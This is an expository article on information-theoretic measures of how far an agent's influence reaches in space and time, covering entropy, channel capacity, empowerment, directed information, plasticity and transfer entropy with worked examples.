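# Measuring how far an agent's influence reaches in space and time

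## Influence, goals and the information theory used to measure them

An agent's reach is how far in space and time its influence or its goals extend. An agent here is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, with or without a mind. Biologists, roboticists and AI safety researchers have proposed several ways to measure reach. Most build on information theory, the mathematics that Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s for sending messages over noisy lines.

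A measure of how far an agent's influence reaches should capture roughly what distinguishes a thermostat, a dog and a person saving for grandchildren. The thermostat reads the temperature of one room and switches a heater, with effects that last minutes. The dog roams a neighbourhood and remembers where it found food yesterday. The person signs a trust deed that will pay out in another country in thirty years. Most people would readily rank the three in that order, from shortest reach to longest. Measuring their reach is harder, because one must first decide which effects count, where and when to look for them, and whether accidental effects count as much as planned ones.

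### Three questions about reach

Suppose a dog lunges for a sausage and knocks a candle into a curtain. The fire changes the street for decades, yet the dog's behaviour was aimed only at the sausage. The question "How far does the dog reach?" has no single answer because it combines three questions.

An agent's influence capacity is what it could bring about by some choice of actions, whether or not it would ever make that choice. A dog asleep in a room full of candles has a large influence capacity because it could start a fire. An agent's exerted influence is the difference its actual behaviour makes. Its goal scale is the size in space and time of the states it works to bring about or maintain. Any of these can be large while another is tiny. If somebody wires a thermostat's relay to a floodgate, the thermostat has a large influence capacity but a goal scale of one room. A person saving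 for their grandchildren has a goal scale of decades but, if the bank fails, may exert no influence on the grandchildren at all.

The best-known picture of reach treats these together. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, the biologist Michael Levin (2019) proposed that every living or artificial system has a "cognitive light cone", a boundary in space and time around the largest goals it can pursue. Levin describes the cone by both what a system can measure and what it tries to affect. A tick's cone is tiny, a dog's covers the neighbourhood but not the next town or the next month, and a human's can span decades and the planet. Levin calls the scheme semi-quantitative. Its diagram has axes for space and time, but there is no formula for where the boundary falls. Several of the measures that follow are attempts to supply such a formula.

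### The loop of action and observation

Nearly all the measures start from the same model, in which time runs in steps. At step t the world is in some state s_t, and the agent receives an observation o_t, which depends on the state and usually leaves most of it out. The agent picks an action a_t, and the world then moves to a new state s_{t+1} with probabilities that depend on s_t and a_t. The agent picks its actions by a rule called its policy, which may draw on memory. The resulting sequence of states is called a trajectory. For the thermostat, the state includes the temperature of every wall and the weather outside, the observation is one temperature reading, and the policy is "on below 20 degrees".

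*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) represents this loop with four variables, for the agent's actuator, sensor and memory, and for the environment. "Sensor" should be read broadly as the set of variables in which a researcher looks for the effects of actions. The researcher can place it in the agent's own eye or in the next town.

Influence capacity depends on how the world responds to actions, not on the agent's policy. Exerted influence depends on both. Goal scale is not shown in the loop as drawn, so an observer has to infer it from behaviour or read it from the agent's internals.

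### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, asked how uncertain one should be about which of several events will occur. The measure should change smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and add up correctly when one breaks a choice into two successive choices. Only one formula, up to the choice of unit, meets all three demands. It is the entropy:

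H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0 bits. The entropy of two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p is usually written H(p).

Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

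The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Let X be the position of a light switch, set by a fair coin flip, and Y the state of the lamp. The mutual information I(X;Y) is 1 bit if the wiring works and 0 if the wire is cut. Mutual information is symmetric, so you learn as much about the switch from seeing the lamp as you learn about the lamp from seeing the switch. This suggests that mutual information alone cannot show which one causes the other.

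Noise can reduce the information a line transmits by more than the share of digits it flips. Shannon considered a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and flips one in a hundred. It transmits 919 bits of information a second, not 990, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. The correct deduction is the receiver's remaining uncertainty about what the sender sent, which is H(0.01), or 0.081 bits per digit. Subtracting only the flipped digits would credit a line that flips half its digits with 500 bits a second, although that line transmits no information and the receiver could do just as well by tossing a coin.

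Mutual information also depends on how often the sender uses each input. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the best case:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

Shannon proved that a suitable code can carry information through a channel at any rate below the channel's capacity, C, with as few errors as one likes, and that no code can do this at a rate above C.

A useful example is the binary channel with error rate p, which takes one of two symbols as input and outputs the other with probability p. The uncertainty about the output is H(p) whichever symbol the sender picks, so H(Y|X) = H(p). The output's entropy H(Y) is at most 1 bit, which it reaches when the sender uses both symbols equally often. The capacity is therefore 1 − H(p).

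| Error rate p | Capacity 1 − H(p), in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.919 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |

The last row is correct under the formula's assumption that the user knows how the switch behaves. A switch that always does the opposite of its label gives that user full control.

The same channel gives a numerical example of the difference between influence capacity and exerted influence. If the switch has p = 0.1 and a person presses "on" nine times in ten, the lamp is lit 82% of the time, and the mutual information between switch and lamp is H(0.82) − H(0.1), about 0.211 bits. If the person always presses "on", the mutual information is 0. The capacity is 0.531 bits in both cases.

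Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, illustrate this distinction with an example from Daniel Polani. A footballer with the ball could send it almost anywhere, but in front of an open goal the wish to score leaves one option, so their measure of the player's "actual" control falls. This is a problem for using bits to measure exerted influence, since the shot may decide the match. Mutual information under the agent's real policy measures how much variation in behaviour shows up in outcomes. An agent that does the same thing every time therefore scores zero, however different the world would be without it. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) raises a related objection to one information-based measure of causal strength, which can fall to zero just because the cause takes a fixed value.

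One more definition is needed. Conditional mutual information is what X tells you about Y when you already know Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

Suppose a hallway lamp has a switch at each end of the hall and is lit whenever the two switches are in different positions. If separate fair coin flips set the switches, learning the position of one switch provides 0 bits of information about whether the lamp is lit, unless you already know the position of the other, in which case it provides 1 bit, enough to determine the answer.

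An agent's knowledge can change its control in the same way. Wilson and colleagues put a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, placed at random. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that gives the cheese's location. At the start, left and right have the same even odds of cheese or shock, so they count as one action because their predicted observations are the same. The capacity from the agent's next action to its next observation is therefore log₂ 2 = 1 bit. After the cue, all three actions lead to different observations, and the capacity is log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits. Inside either arm, which the agent can't leave, the capacity is 0. These figures are calculated from the agent's beliefs about the maze, which the experimenters had set to be correct. If those beliefs were false, the control the agent believes it has would differ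 from the control it could have. The capacity also depends on what the agent senses. In the standard software version of the maze, the observations include the agent's position, so every action leads to a different observation and the capacity is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything.

### How influence fades along a chain

Suppose X affects Y, Y affects Z, and X has no other route to Z. The data processing inequality then holds:

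I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Later stages of a chain cannot gain information about its start. If a yes-or-no instruction passes along a line of messengers, each of whom gets it wrong one time in ten, the capacity after one messenger is 0.531 bits. After two, the message is wrong if exactly one of them made an error, which has probability 0.18, and the capacity falls to 0.320 bits. It is 0.198 bits after three messengers and about 0.008 after ten.

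This calculation is close to a measurement of reach. Information is measured in bits, so to get a distance or a duration, one moves the sensor further away or later in time and records how the information falls. In the messenger example the information never reaches zero, so any limit on the influence depends on a chosen threshold. The rate of decay also depends on how the instruction is carried. Messengers who carry it in writing, with copies, make far fewer mistakes, which is how a trust deed can remain effective for thirty years. Redundancy slows the loss of information, but no later stage can restore what has already been lost.

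The inequality also applies inside the loop, where actions affect observations only through states. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that the capacity from actions to the final observation cannot exceed the capacity from actions to the final state. Influence capacity computed at an agent's own senses is therefore a lower bound on its influence capacity over the world. The two capacities are equal only if the observation distinguishes all the reachable states that the best choice of actions uses. A thermostat's heater, for example, also dries the air and warms the flat upstairs, but the thermostat's reading doesn't reflect either effect.

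### Observing a variable and setting it

So far we have assumed that the input can vary independently, which is seldom true in records of real behaviour. Suppose a dog waits at the front door shortly before six on working days, and its owner comes home at six. If half the days are working days, the dog's position carries 1 bit about whether the owner will arrive. But if someone carries the dog to the door on a Sunday, nobody arrives. The day of the week determines both events, so conditional on the day the mutual information is 0. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) makes the general point that the mutual information of a plain channel can be interpreted causally, but in a wider network a common cause can make it misleading.

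Judea Pearl's causal theory uses different notation for observing a variable and setting it. p(y|x) is the probability of y among cases where x is observed, and p(y|do(x)) is the probability of y when someone sets x by intervention, cutting it off from its usual causes. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) explains that passive data determine the first probability but generally not the second, however much data one has. Finding the second requires intervening, or knowing enough about which variables affect which to work out what an intervention would do.

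The opposite error is to infer from zero mutual information that there is no influence. A perfect thermostat keeps a room at exactly 20 degrees by running the heater harder on cold days. The heater's output varies but the room's temperature does not, so the mutual information between them is 0. An analyst with only these records might conclude that the heater does nothing, but if the analyst set the heater at random, the room's temperature would change with it.

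Feedback of this kind is the normal condition of an agent that reacts to what it observes. Directed information is a version of mutual information made for it. It counts, step by step, what the actions so far tell you about the present state beyond what the earlier states already told you:

I(A→S) = Σ_t I(A_1,…,A_t ; S_t | S_0,…,S_{t−1})

*Directed Information* (2026) splits the ordinary mutual information between two processes into a part that runs forward from the first to the second and a part that runs back. The backward part equals the average difference between observing the first process and setting it. For capacity-based measures, Salge and colleagues require a channel built from interventions. They allow data recorded without intervening only if one can rule out any common cause and any influence of the sensor on the action.

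### How capacity, behaviour and goals limit one another

With these definitions, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a chain of bounds. They consider a person who holds one of N possible goals, G, and acts on it, producing a trajectory ξ while an AI assistant acts alongside. Then

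B ≤ I(G;ξ) ≤ I(A→ξ) ≤ C

C is the capacity from the person's actions to the trajectory, and I(A→ξ) is the directed information that the person's actual behaviour generates. I(A→ξ) cannot exceed C, because C is the maximum over a set of behaviours that includes the actual one. I(G;ξ) is how much an observer would learn about the person's goal from the trajectory. It cannot exceed the directed information, because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions. B is a lower bound that rises with the person's chance of attaining each goal if they pursued it.

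None of the inequalities holds in reverse. A control panel with a thousand dials that affect nothing the person cares about has enormous capacity but serves no goal. The reversed light switch fails differently, because a person who wants the lamp on presses "on" and gets darkness, while one who wants darkness gets light. The trajectory reveals the goal perfectly (1 bit out of 1), yet neither person ever gets what they wanted. The formula for capacity relies on someone noticing the reversal, which neither has done. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated random one-step environments that excluded both kinds of failure by design, and the scores still agreed on which state was best only about as often as a coin flip.

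The bounds concern whether a person attains a goal, regardless of the goal's size. "Turn on the lamp" and "pay for a grandchild's schooling in 2056" each count as one of N candidates, so a goal's scale must be measured separately.

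## Empowerment and how it depends on the time horizon

Empowerment is the most direct measure of influence capacity. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, both as a drive for robots with no particular task and as a hypothesis about animals. They proposed that an organism benefits from keeping its options open, even before it knows what it will need them for. Salge and colleagues compare this to owning a corkscrew, which most people would rather have than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

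Suppose the world is in state s. The agent takes n actions, A_1 to A_n, and the sensor then reads S_n. The n-step empowerment of state s is

E_n(s) = max over p(a_1,…,a_n) of I(A_1,…,A_n ; S_n | s)

Empowerment is channel capacity, with the whole sequence of actions as the input and a single later reading as the output. In the original version, the agent follows an open-loop plan: it fixes the sequence in advance and observes nothing until the end. The n actions can then be treated as one big action, which greatly simplifies the mathematics.

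Two drivers at the same crossroads with the same car and the same fuel have the same empowerment, even if one of them always drives straight home.

### Why the formula takes a maximum

Empowerment is computed by maximizing mutual information over all distributions of actions. Giving every action equal probability would be easier, but *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) shows that this can understate the agent's control. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to state 1 and one leads to state 2. If it picks at random, it nearly always ends up in state 1, and the outcome carries only about 0.08 bits of information about the action. Yet the agent can choose freely between two outcomes, which is 1 bit of control. Maximizing gives the full bit, because the best distribution puts half the probability on the action that leads to state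 2 and spreads the other half over the remaining 99.

Longer horizons make the problem worse. Jung and colleagues give an example with two actions and three states, one of them a dead end. From the state next to the dead end, the agent has two distinguishable futures, falling in or staying out, so its empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon from one step to five. If all action sequences are equally likely, the figure drops from 1 bit at one step to about 0.2 bits at five, because all but one of the 32 five-step sequences end in the dead end. Such an average would make almost any agent's influence seem to fade with time, because most random sequences of actions achieve nothing in particular.

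The maximum also has a drawback, because it counts action sequences the agent would never choose or think of. Effective empowerment uses the agent's actual policy instead of the maximum, so it measures the influence the agent exerts.

### Computing empowerment with and without noise

If every action sequence has one certain outcome, then H(S_n|A_1,…,A_n) is 0, and only the entropy of the outcomes is left to maximise. That entropy is largest when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely, so

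E_n(s) = log₂(number of different readings the agent can reach in n steps)

An agent that can reach eight states has 3 bits.

With noise, one has to search for the best distribution. The usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published in 1972. It works like this:

1. Give every action sequence a the same probability.
2. Work out how likely each outcome s' is overall, p(s').
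3. For each sequence, compute how distinctive its outcomes are: d(a) = Σ p(s'|a) log₂[p(s'|a)/p(s')], summed over the outcomes.
4. Average d(a) over the sequences, using their current probabilities. This is the current estimate of empowerment. Stop if it has barely changed since the last round.
5. Otherwise multiply each sequence's probability by 2^d(a), rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and go back to step 2.

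For example, suppose a lamp has three buttons. One turns it on, one turns it off, and the third turns it on or off by a coin flip. If a person presses all three equally often, the lamp is lit half the time. The "on" and "off" buttons then have d = 1 and the coin-flip button has d = 0, so the first estimate is 0.667 bits. Step 5 doubles the weight of the "on" and "off" buttons, and the probabilities become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The next estimates are 0.8, 0.889 and 0.941 bits, and they approach 1 bit as the coin-flip button's probability shrinks towards zero. In the example with 100 actions, one round gives the right answer.

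### Why long horizons are expensive

An agent with five actions has 5ⁿ sequences of length n. That is 3,125 at n = 5, nearly ten million at n = 10 and about 95 trillion at n = 20. In a small world without noise, we can list the states the agent can reach after one step, then after two, and so on, without listing the sequences. This doesn't work with noise, because two sequences that can end in the same states may do so with different probabilities, and the algorithm needs the probabilities for every sequence. For continuous states, Jung and colleagues estimate d(a) from random samples. The number of operations in each round then grows with the square of the number of sequences, and their experiments typically used horizons of three or five steps.

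One way to avoid trying every action sequence is to sample some of them. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, draw m sequences at random in a world without noise, count the different outcomes and take the logarithm. A state that a random sequence reaches with probability p appears in the sample with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. If ten states are reachable and equally likely, far fewer than 50 samples give a good estimate. If one state has probability 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each, 100 samples find fewer than seven of the ten on average, so the estimate is about 2.7 bits instead of the true 3.3.

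This error is especially bad for measuring reach, because the most distant effects usually come from rare sequences. On a grid with four moves and "stay", only one five-step sequence in 3,125 ends five cells to the east, and only one 20-step sequence in 95 trillion ends 20 cells to the east. Similarly, a person who picked actions at random for thirty years would almost certainly never sign a trust deed. A random sample of sequences therefore finds the middle of the reachable area and misses its edges.

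Gaussian approximations suit systems such as robot arms, where actions and readings vary continuously. They assume that the reading is a linear function of the actions plus bell-shaped noise, and they cap the strength of the actions. Without noise the capacity would be infinite, since a number with unlimited decimal places can carry unlimited information. With one action and one reading, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + P/N), where P is the variance that the actions produce at the sensor and N is the variance of the noise. With several actions and readings, linear algebra splits the problem into separate channels of this kind and divides the available strength among them.

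*Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) replaced Blahut–Arimoto with a related Gaussian method for high-dimensional actions and tested it on a simulated pendulum, where empowerment was highest with the pendulum balanced upright. But a linear model is only accurate for small changes. Salge and colleagues note that it blurs the moments when a new option appears, such as when a box comes within pushing distance. The cap on strength also affects the result. In their pendulum, a stronger motor creates a second peak of empowerment where the pendulum hangs straight down.

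A third approach turns the calculation into a guessing game. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network q to guess which actions the agent took from the states before and after. The better the guesses, the more information the outcome carries about the actions:

I(A ; S_n | s) ≥ H(A|s) + average of log₂ q(A | s, S_n)

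For the switch that works nine times in ten, a network that learns the true odds gives 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, which is the capacity. An untrained network that always predicts fifty-fifty odds gives 0. The method needs only examples of what happened, not a model of the world's probabilities, so it works even when the agent sees raw images. But a low estimate could mean either a powerless agent or a badly trained network.

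### Empowerment on a grid as the horizon grows

In one example, an agent on an open grid can move one cell north, east, south or west, or stay where it is, and its sensor reads its own position. After n steps it can be in any of the 2n² + 2n + 1 cells at most n moves away, which form a diamond. The table compares the open grid with a room of 10 by 10 cells.

| Horizon n | Open grid, in bits | Room, starting near the centre | Room, starting in a corner |
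|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 2.58 |
| 5 | 5.93 | 5.88 | 4.39 |
| 10 | 7.79 | 6.64 | 6.00 |
| 18 | 9.42 | 6.64 | 6.64 |

On the open grid the curve keeps rising, but slowly. Each doubling of the horizon roughly quadruples the number of cells the agent can reach, which adds about 2 bits. In a corridor, each doubling would add 1 bit, so one has to know the shape of the space to convert empowerment into a distance. In the room the curve levels off at log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, once the agent can reach every cell. That takes 10 steps from near the centre and 18 from a corner.

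The first published example, by Klyubin and colleagues, was a 10-by-10 maze with internal walls. Five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or about 11 to 46 reachable cells, compared with 61 in open space without walls. Cells with high empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, so empowerment over only five steps reflected something about the layout of the whole maze.

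This can't hold in general, because nothing more than n steps away affects n-step empowerment. At n = 1, an agent with walls just beyond its neighbouring cells scores the same as one in an open field. Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi and found that it was higher in a waiting passenger's cell and up to two cells away. Two moves and a pick-up use up the three steps, so a passenger further away would not change the value.

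### Flat landscapes

A longer horizon would remedy this, but it can also make empowerment the same everywhere. With 100 steps, an agent in the 10-by-10 room can reach every cell from every other cell, so its empowerment is 6.64 bits wherever it stands. The agent then can't use empowerment to decide where to go.

A very rich sensor has the same effect. If the sensor records every action the agent has taken, no two action sequences give the same reading, and five-step empowerment is log₂ 3,125, or 11.6 bits, everywhere, including in the corner of a cell with no door. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". Agents that can do and know everything find no place better than any other, and they have to act through more limited beings to get involved, as the gods did at Troy.

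The two kinds of flatness mean different things for measuring reach. When a long horizon flattens the map of the room, the figure still measures reach, because 6.64 bits is the size of the room and the agent can get anywhere in it. When a sensor records the agent's own actions, the figure only counts how many things the agent could have done, and would be the same if none of them affected the world. Anyone using empowerment to measure reach therefore has to keep the agent's record of its own behaviour out of the sensor.

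### The sensor sets the spatial side of the measure

The horizon sets when effects are measured, and the sensor sets which effects are measured and where. Klyubin and colleagues showed this with a box in the middle of a grid. If the agent can push the box but the sensor records only the agent's position, five-step empowerment is the same everywhere, as if the box weren't there. Although the agent's abilities don't change, empowerment is higher near the box if the sensor also records the box's position, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. A box fixed to the floor lowers empowerment nearby because it blocks the agent's way, and adding its position to the sensor changes nothing.

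This complicates the idea of measuring spatial reach by moving the sensor further away. For the thermostat, capacity would drop almost to zero outside the flat. For the person with a trust deed, it would depend on what the distant sensor recorded. A sensor that recorded air temperature in the grandchild's town would detect no influence, while one that recorded bank balances would detect a great deal. No sensor is neutral, since even one that recorded everything would mix the bank balance with the position of every air molecule the person disturbs.

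As in the T-shaped maze, the empowerment value also depends on what the agent knows. Salge and colleagues (2014) describe an agent on an endless grid with four moves and a sensor that gives its coordinates. The agent calculates its one-step empowerment as 2 bits if it knows where it starts and 0 if it doesn't, although its moves work just as well in both cases.

### How long the effect of one action lasts

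An agent's n-step empowerment does not measure how far ahead its influence extends, as the example of a switch shows. Suppose that at every step, with probability 0.1, something knocks the switch into a random position. A random position is right half the time, so one step after a person sets the switch, it is wrong with probability 0.05. The capacity is 1 − H(0.05), or 0.714 bits. After k steps with no further presses, the switch is wrong with probability (1 − 0.9^k)/2.

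| Steps | Bits that one press carries after this many steps | Empowerment at this horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| 5 | 0.269 | 0.714 |
| 10 | 0.090 | 0.714 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.714 |

The effect of a single press is almost gone after 20 steps, yet 20-step empowerment is as high as one-step empowerment, because the person can wait nineteen steps and then set the switch with the twentieth action. Empowerment would still be 0.714 at a million steps.

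The empowerment column shows how much control the agent will have over the world at time n if it is still there and still acting. The other column shows how much of what the agent does now will remain at time n. Only the second quantity has a good claim to be called temporal reach. A thermostat that stays on the wall will have as much control over the room in ten years as it has today, but nobody would say that its influence extends ten years. The trust deed is remarkable because it works after the person who signed it has stopped acting.

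There is something to be said on the other side. Much of what people achieve in the long run takes many actions, and a measure that allows only one would miss it. No single brick makes a cathedral. A compromise is to let the agent act for m steps and then read the sensor after a further delay of k steps:

C(m,k) = max over p(a_1,…,a_m) of I(A_1,…,A_m ; S_{m+k} | s)

Ordinary n-step empowerment is C(n,0). The capacity of a single press, read after j steps, is C(1,j−1). Salge and colleagues' general definition allows such a delay because it requires only that the sensor's variables come later than the actions. A cathedral builder would have a high C(m,k) for a large m and a k of hundreds of years.

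Computing C(m,k) requires an assumption about what happens during the delay. If the agent continues to behave as usual, it may undo its own effect, as a thermostat does when it corrects a disturbance. If the agent disappears, other people may sustain or reverse the effect. Once this assumption is fixed, the data processing inequality guarantees that C(m,k) never rises as the delay grows, provided the sensor records the full state. C(m,k) can rise if the sensor records only part of the state. For example, someone who posts a letter to another town has no influence on a sensor's readings there until the letter arrives.

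The curve's shape may also make an arbitrary threshold unnecessary. In the switch example, the information eventually falls by 19% at every step, so it halves about every 3.3 steps, and this half-life can serve as the temporal reach. This only works for influence that fades by a constant proportion at each step, which excludes cases such as a contract that holds in full until its expiry date.

### Letting the agent look before it acts

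Open-loop plans don't let an agent respond to what it observes along the way, which almost every agent does. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a lamp's switch is wired straight or crossed, and an indicator then shows which. If a person has to choose their actions in advance, the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off whatever they plan, so two-step empowerment is 0 bits, even though a person who can check the indicator before pressing the switch can have the lamp on or off as they please.

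Philippe Capdepuy, in doctoral work at the University of Hertfordshire, allowed for feedback by maximising over policies and using directed information:

E_n = max over policies of I(A_1,…,A_n → O_1,…,O_n)

Salge and colleagues expected that feedback would seldom make much difference and would make the computation much harder. The first expectation may be right for five steps in a maze, but it seems unlikely to hold over long horizons, where a plan that ignores everything that happens along the way is usually worthless.

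*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) extends Capdepuy's version so that one can choose separate windows of time for the actions and the observations. The paper states that the extended measure reduces to the 2005 measure for agents that act open-loop. However, its proof counts all the observations along the way, while the 2005 formula uses only the last. In the crossed switch, the final state of the lamp alone gives no information about which button the person pressed, but the lamp and the indicator together determine it. The 2005 formula therefore gives 0 bits, and counting all the observations gives 1 bit.

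Directed information is a poor measure of how long influence lasts because it leaves out whatever earlier observations already revealed. Suppose the person sets the unreliable switch once and can see its position at every step. By the tenth step, the first nine observations already contain everything the press could reveal about the tenth, so the directed information from the press to the tenth observation is 0, even though the plain mutual information between them is 0.090 bits. Directed information is suited to showing when an effect first appears, and a delayed capacity such as C(m,k) to showing whether it is still there.

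### Plasticity and the trade-off with empowerment

Abel and colleagues also define an agent's plasticity as the directed information from its observations to its actions, which measures how much the agent responds to what it observes. In their framework, the agent and the environment each take the history so far and produce the next symbol, possibly at random, and one's actions are the other's observations. An agent's plasticity therefore equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. In two-player poker, the degree to which Alice's play influences Bob's is both her empowerment and his plasticity.

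This result concerns one agent in one environment, with no maximum on either side. "Empowerment" here therefore means exerted influence, and it has the weakness shown by the example of the footballer in front of the open goal, since behaviour that never varies scores zero. Plasticity has a corresponding weakness. In an environment with no randomness, every agent has zero plasticity, because the observations could not have turned out differently. On this definition, even someone who changes their life because of what they read in an encyclopedia does not count as having responded to anything.

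The trade-off arises because the forward and backward parts of the mutual information share one limit: neither the actions nor the observations can carry more than their maximum entropy. Over n steps, with |A| possible actions and |O| possible observations,

empowerment + plasticity ≤ n · log₂ min(|A|, |O|)

Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the room at one end, the light changes at random whatever the mouse does, so the mouse can learn from it but not control it. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new by watching. The lever's control over the light increases gradually across the rooms in between.

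The trade-off matters more the closer an agent comes to the limit. With 1,000 possible actions and 1,000 possible observations, the limit over 100 steps is almost 1,000 bits, so an agent with 10 bits in each direction could increase both many times over. The trade-off applies only when both quantities are measured over the same actions and observations, so an agent can learn for a while and then use what it has learned.

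*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) takes a first step towards agents that maximise plasticity. A Bellman equation defines the value of a situation as the immediate gain plus the value of what comes next, discounted by a factor γ below 1. Researchers had already written one for empowerment. In the equation for plasticity, the gain at each step is how much the agent's next action depends on the state it has just entered, given the previous state and action. Lucas and Precup prove that the equation has exactly one solution and that some deterministic policy achieves it. Discounting replaces the sharp cut-off at n steps with a gradual one, so distant effects still count.

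In one test, an agent maximising plasticity could cross a bridge into a room where it could move freely or into another where every action sent it to a random place, and it chose the random room. Every surprise there gives the agent something to respond to, even though there is nothing to learn. In a smaller test with two states, the policy that maximised plasticity reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity and had no empowerment.

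### Several agents in one world

All the examples so far have one agent, or treat other agents as part of the environment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) computes empowerment for many agents at once. For each agent, its own actions are the signal and everyone else's are noise. The calculation finds the best distribution of actions for each agent in turn, given the others' distributions, and repeats until no agent could do better by changing its own. It uses the Gaussian approximation to keep the computation manageable.

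In one simulation, an elastic cord joined the tips of two motorised pendulums, and each pendulum moved to increase its empowerment over its own angle. When one had a much stronger motor, it usually swung upright and held the other down. With similar motors, both could get upright, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum would. When one pendulum instead worked to increase the other's empowerment, the other could get upright with a motor too weak to do it alone. An agent's capacity for influence therefore depends on what the other agents in its world are trying to do, so a measurement taken when it is alone may not hold when others are present.

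The second simulation was a flock of 125 agents that tended to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. When the agents followed only this tendency, they were soon all moving in the same direction, and each lost most of its control over its own heading. When every agent acted to keep its empowerment high, the flock split into two streams going in opposite directions.

The flock also provides a measurement of spatial reach. Shah and colleagues calculated how strongly each agent's later state responds to every other agent's actions, and grouped the results by distance. The average was about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for pairs less than 1.76 units apart, 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ for those up to 3.52 units apart, and 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the most distant group. Capacity would fall even faster, because for weak signals it is proportional to the square of this response. So over the horizon of the calculation, an agent in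 practice influences only its neighbours. An agent's empowerment score doesn't include this influence, because its sensor records only its own heading. Its effect on its neighbours appears as noise in their scores.

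## Transfer entropy and predictive information from recorded behaviour

Empowerment depends on how the world would respond to actions the agent never takes, so computing it requires a model of the world or the freedom to experiment. Often neither is available. A doctor may have one night's recording of a patient's heart and breathing, and a historian may have only the letters two people exchanged. Measures that need only a record of what happened are useful in such cases, but they can at best measure exerted influence, because a record contains what the agent did and not what it could have done.

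The two best-known measures of this kind are transfer entropy, which compares the records of two processes, and predictive information, which compares one process's past with its future.

### Prediction beyond the target's own past

The physicist Thomas Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000), wanted to separate what one process passes to another from what the two merely have in common. Transfer entropy is how much one process's past improves prediction of another beyond what the other's own past gives. For a source X and a target Y, it is

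T(X→Y) = I(Y_{t+1} ; X_t,…,X_{t−l+1} | Y_t,…,Y_{t−k+1})

The analyst chooses how many past states of the target (k) and of the source (l) to take into account, and often sets l to 1. Directed information is essentially a running total of transfer entropies.

Suppose X is a fair coin tossed at every step, and Y copies the last toss. Y's past doesn't help predict its next state, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. X's last toss removes all of it, so T(X→Y) is 1 bit. T(Y→X) is 0, because Y's record doesn't help predict the next toss. If Y miscopies one toss in ten, at random, T(X→Y) falls to 0.531 bits, the capacity of the unreliable switch.

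Now suppose X is a state that flips with probability 0.1 at each step, rather than a series of tosses, and Y still copies it perfectly. X's present state and Y's next state still share 1 bit. But Y's present state already predicts its next one correctly nine times in ten, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is only the remaining 0.469 bits. If X alternates strictly between its two states, the transfer entropy is 0, although Y still copies X at every step.

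For an example with real data, Schreiber used a recording of the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping person with sleep apnea. With a half-second delay, the mutual information between the two signals was almost the same in both directions. Transfer entropy was higher from heart to breath than from breath to heart over a wide range of measurement resolutions, which fits the observation that the patient breathed in bursts when the heart rate crossed a threshold. Schreiber added that both signals could be responding to something else.

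### Turning an average into a map

Transfer entropy is an average over the whole record. Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008), in *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems*, took the average apart to get a value for each moment:

t(X→Y) = log₂ [ p(y_{t+1} | Y's past, x_t) / p(y_{t+1} | Y's past) ]

For the copier that errs one time in ten, each correct copy scores log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, and each mistake scores log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits. The average is 0.531 bits. A negative value means that relying on the source at that moment would have made the prediction worse.

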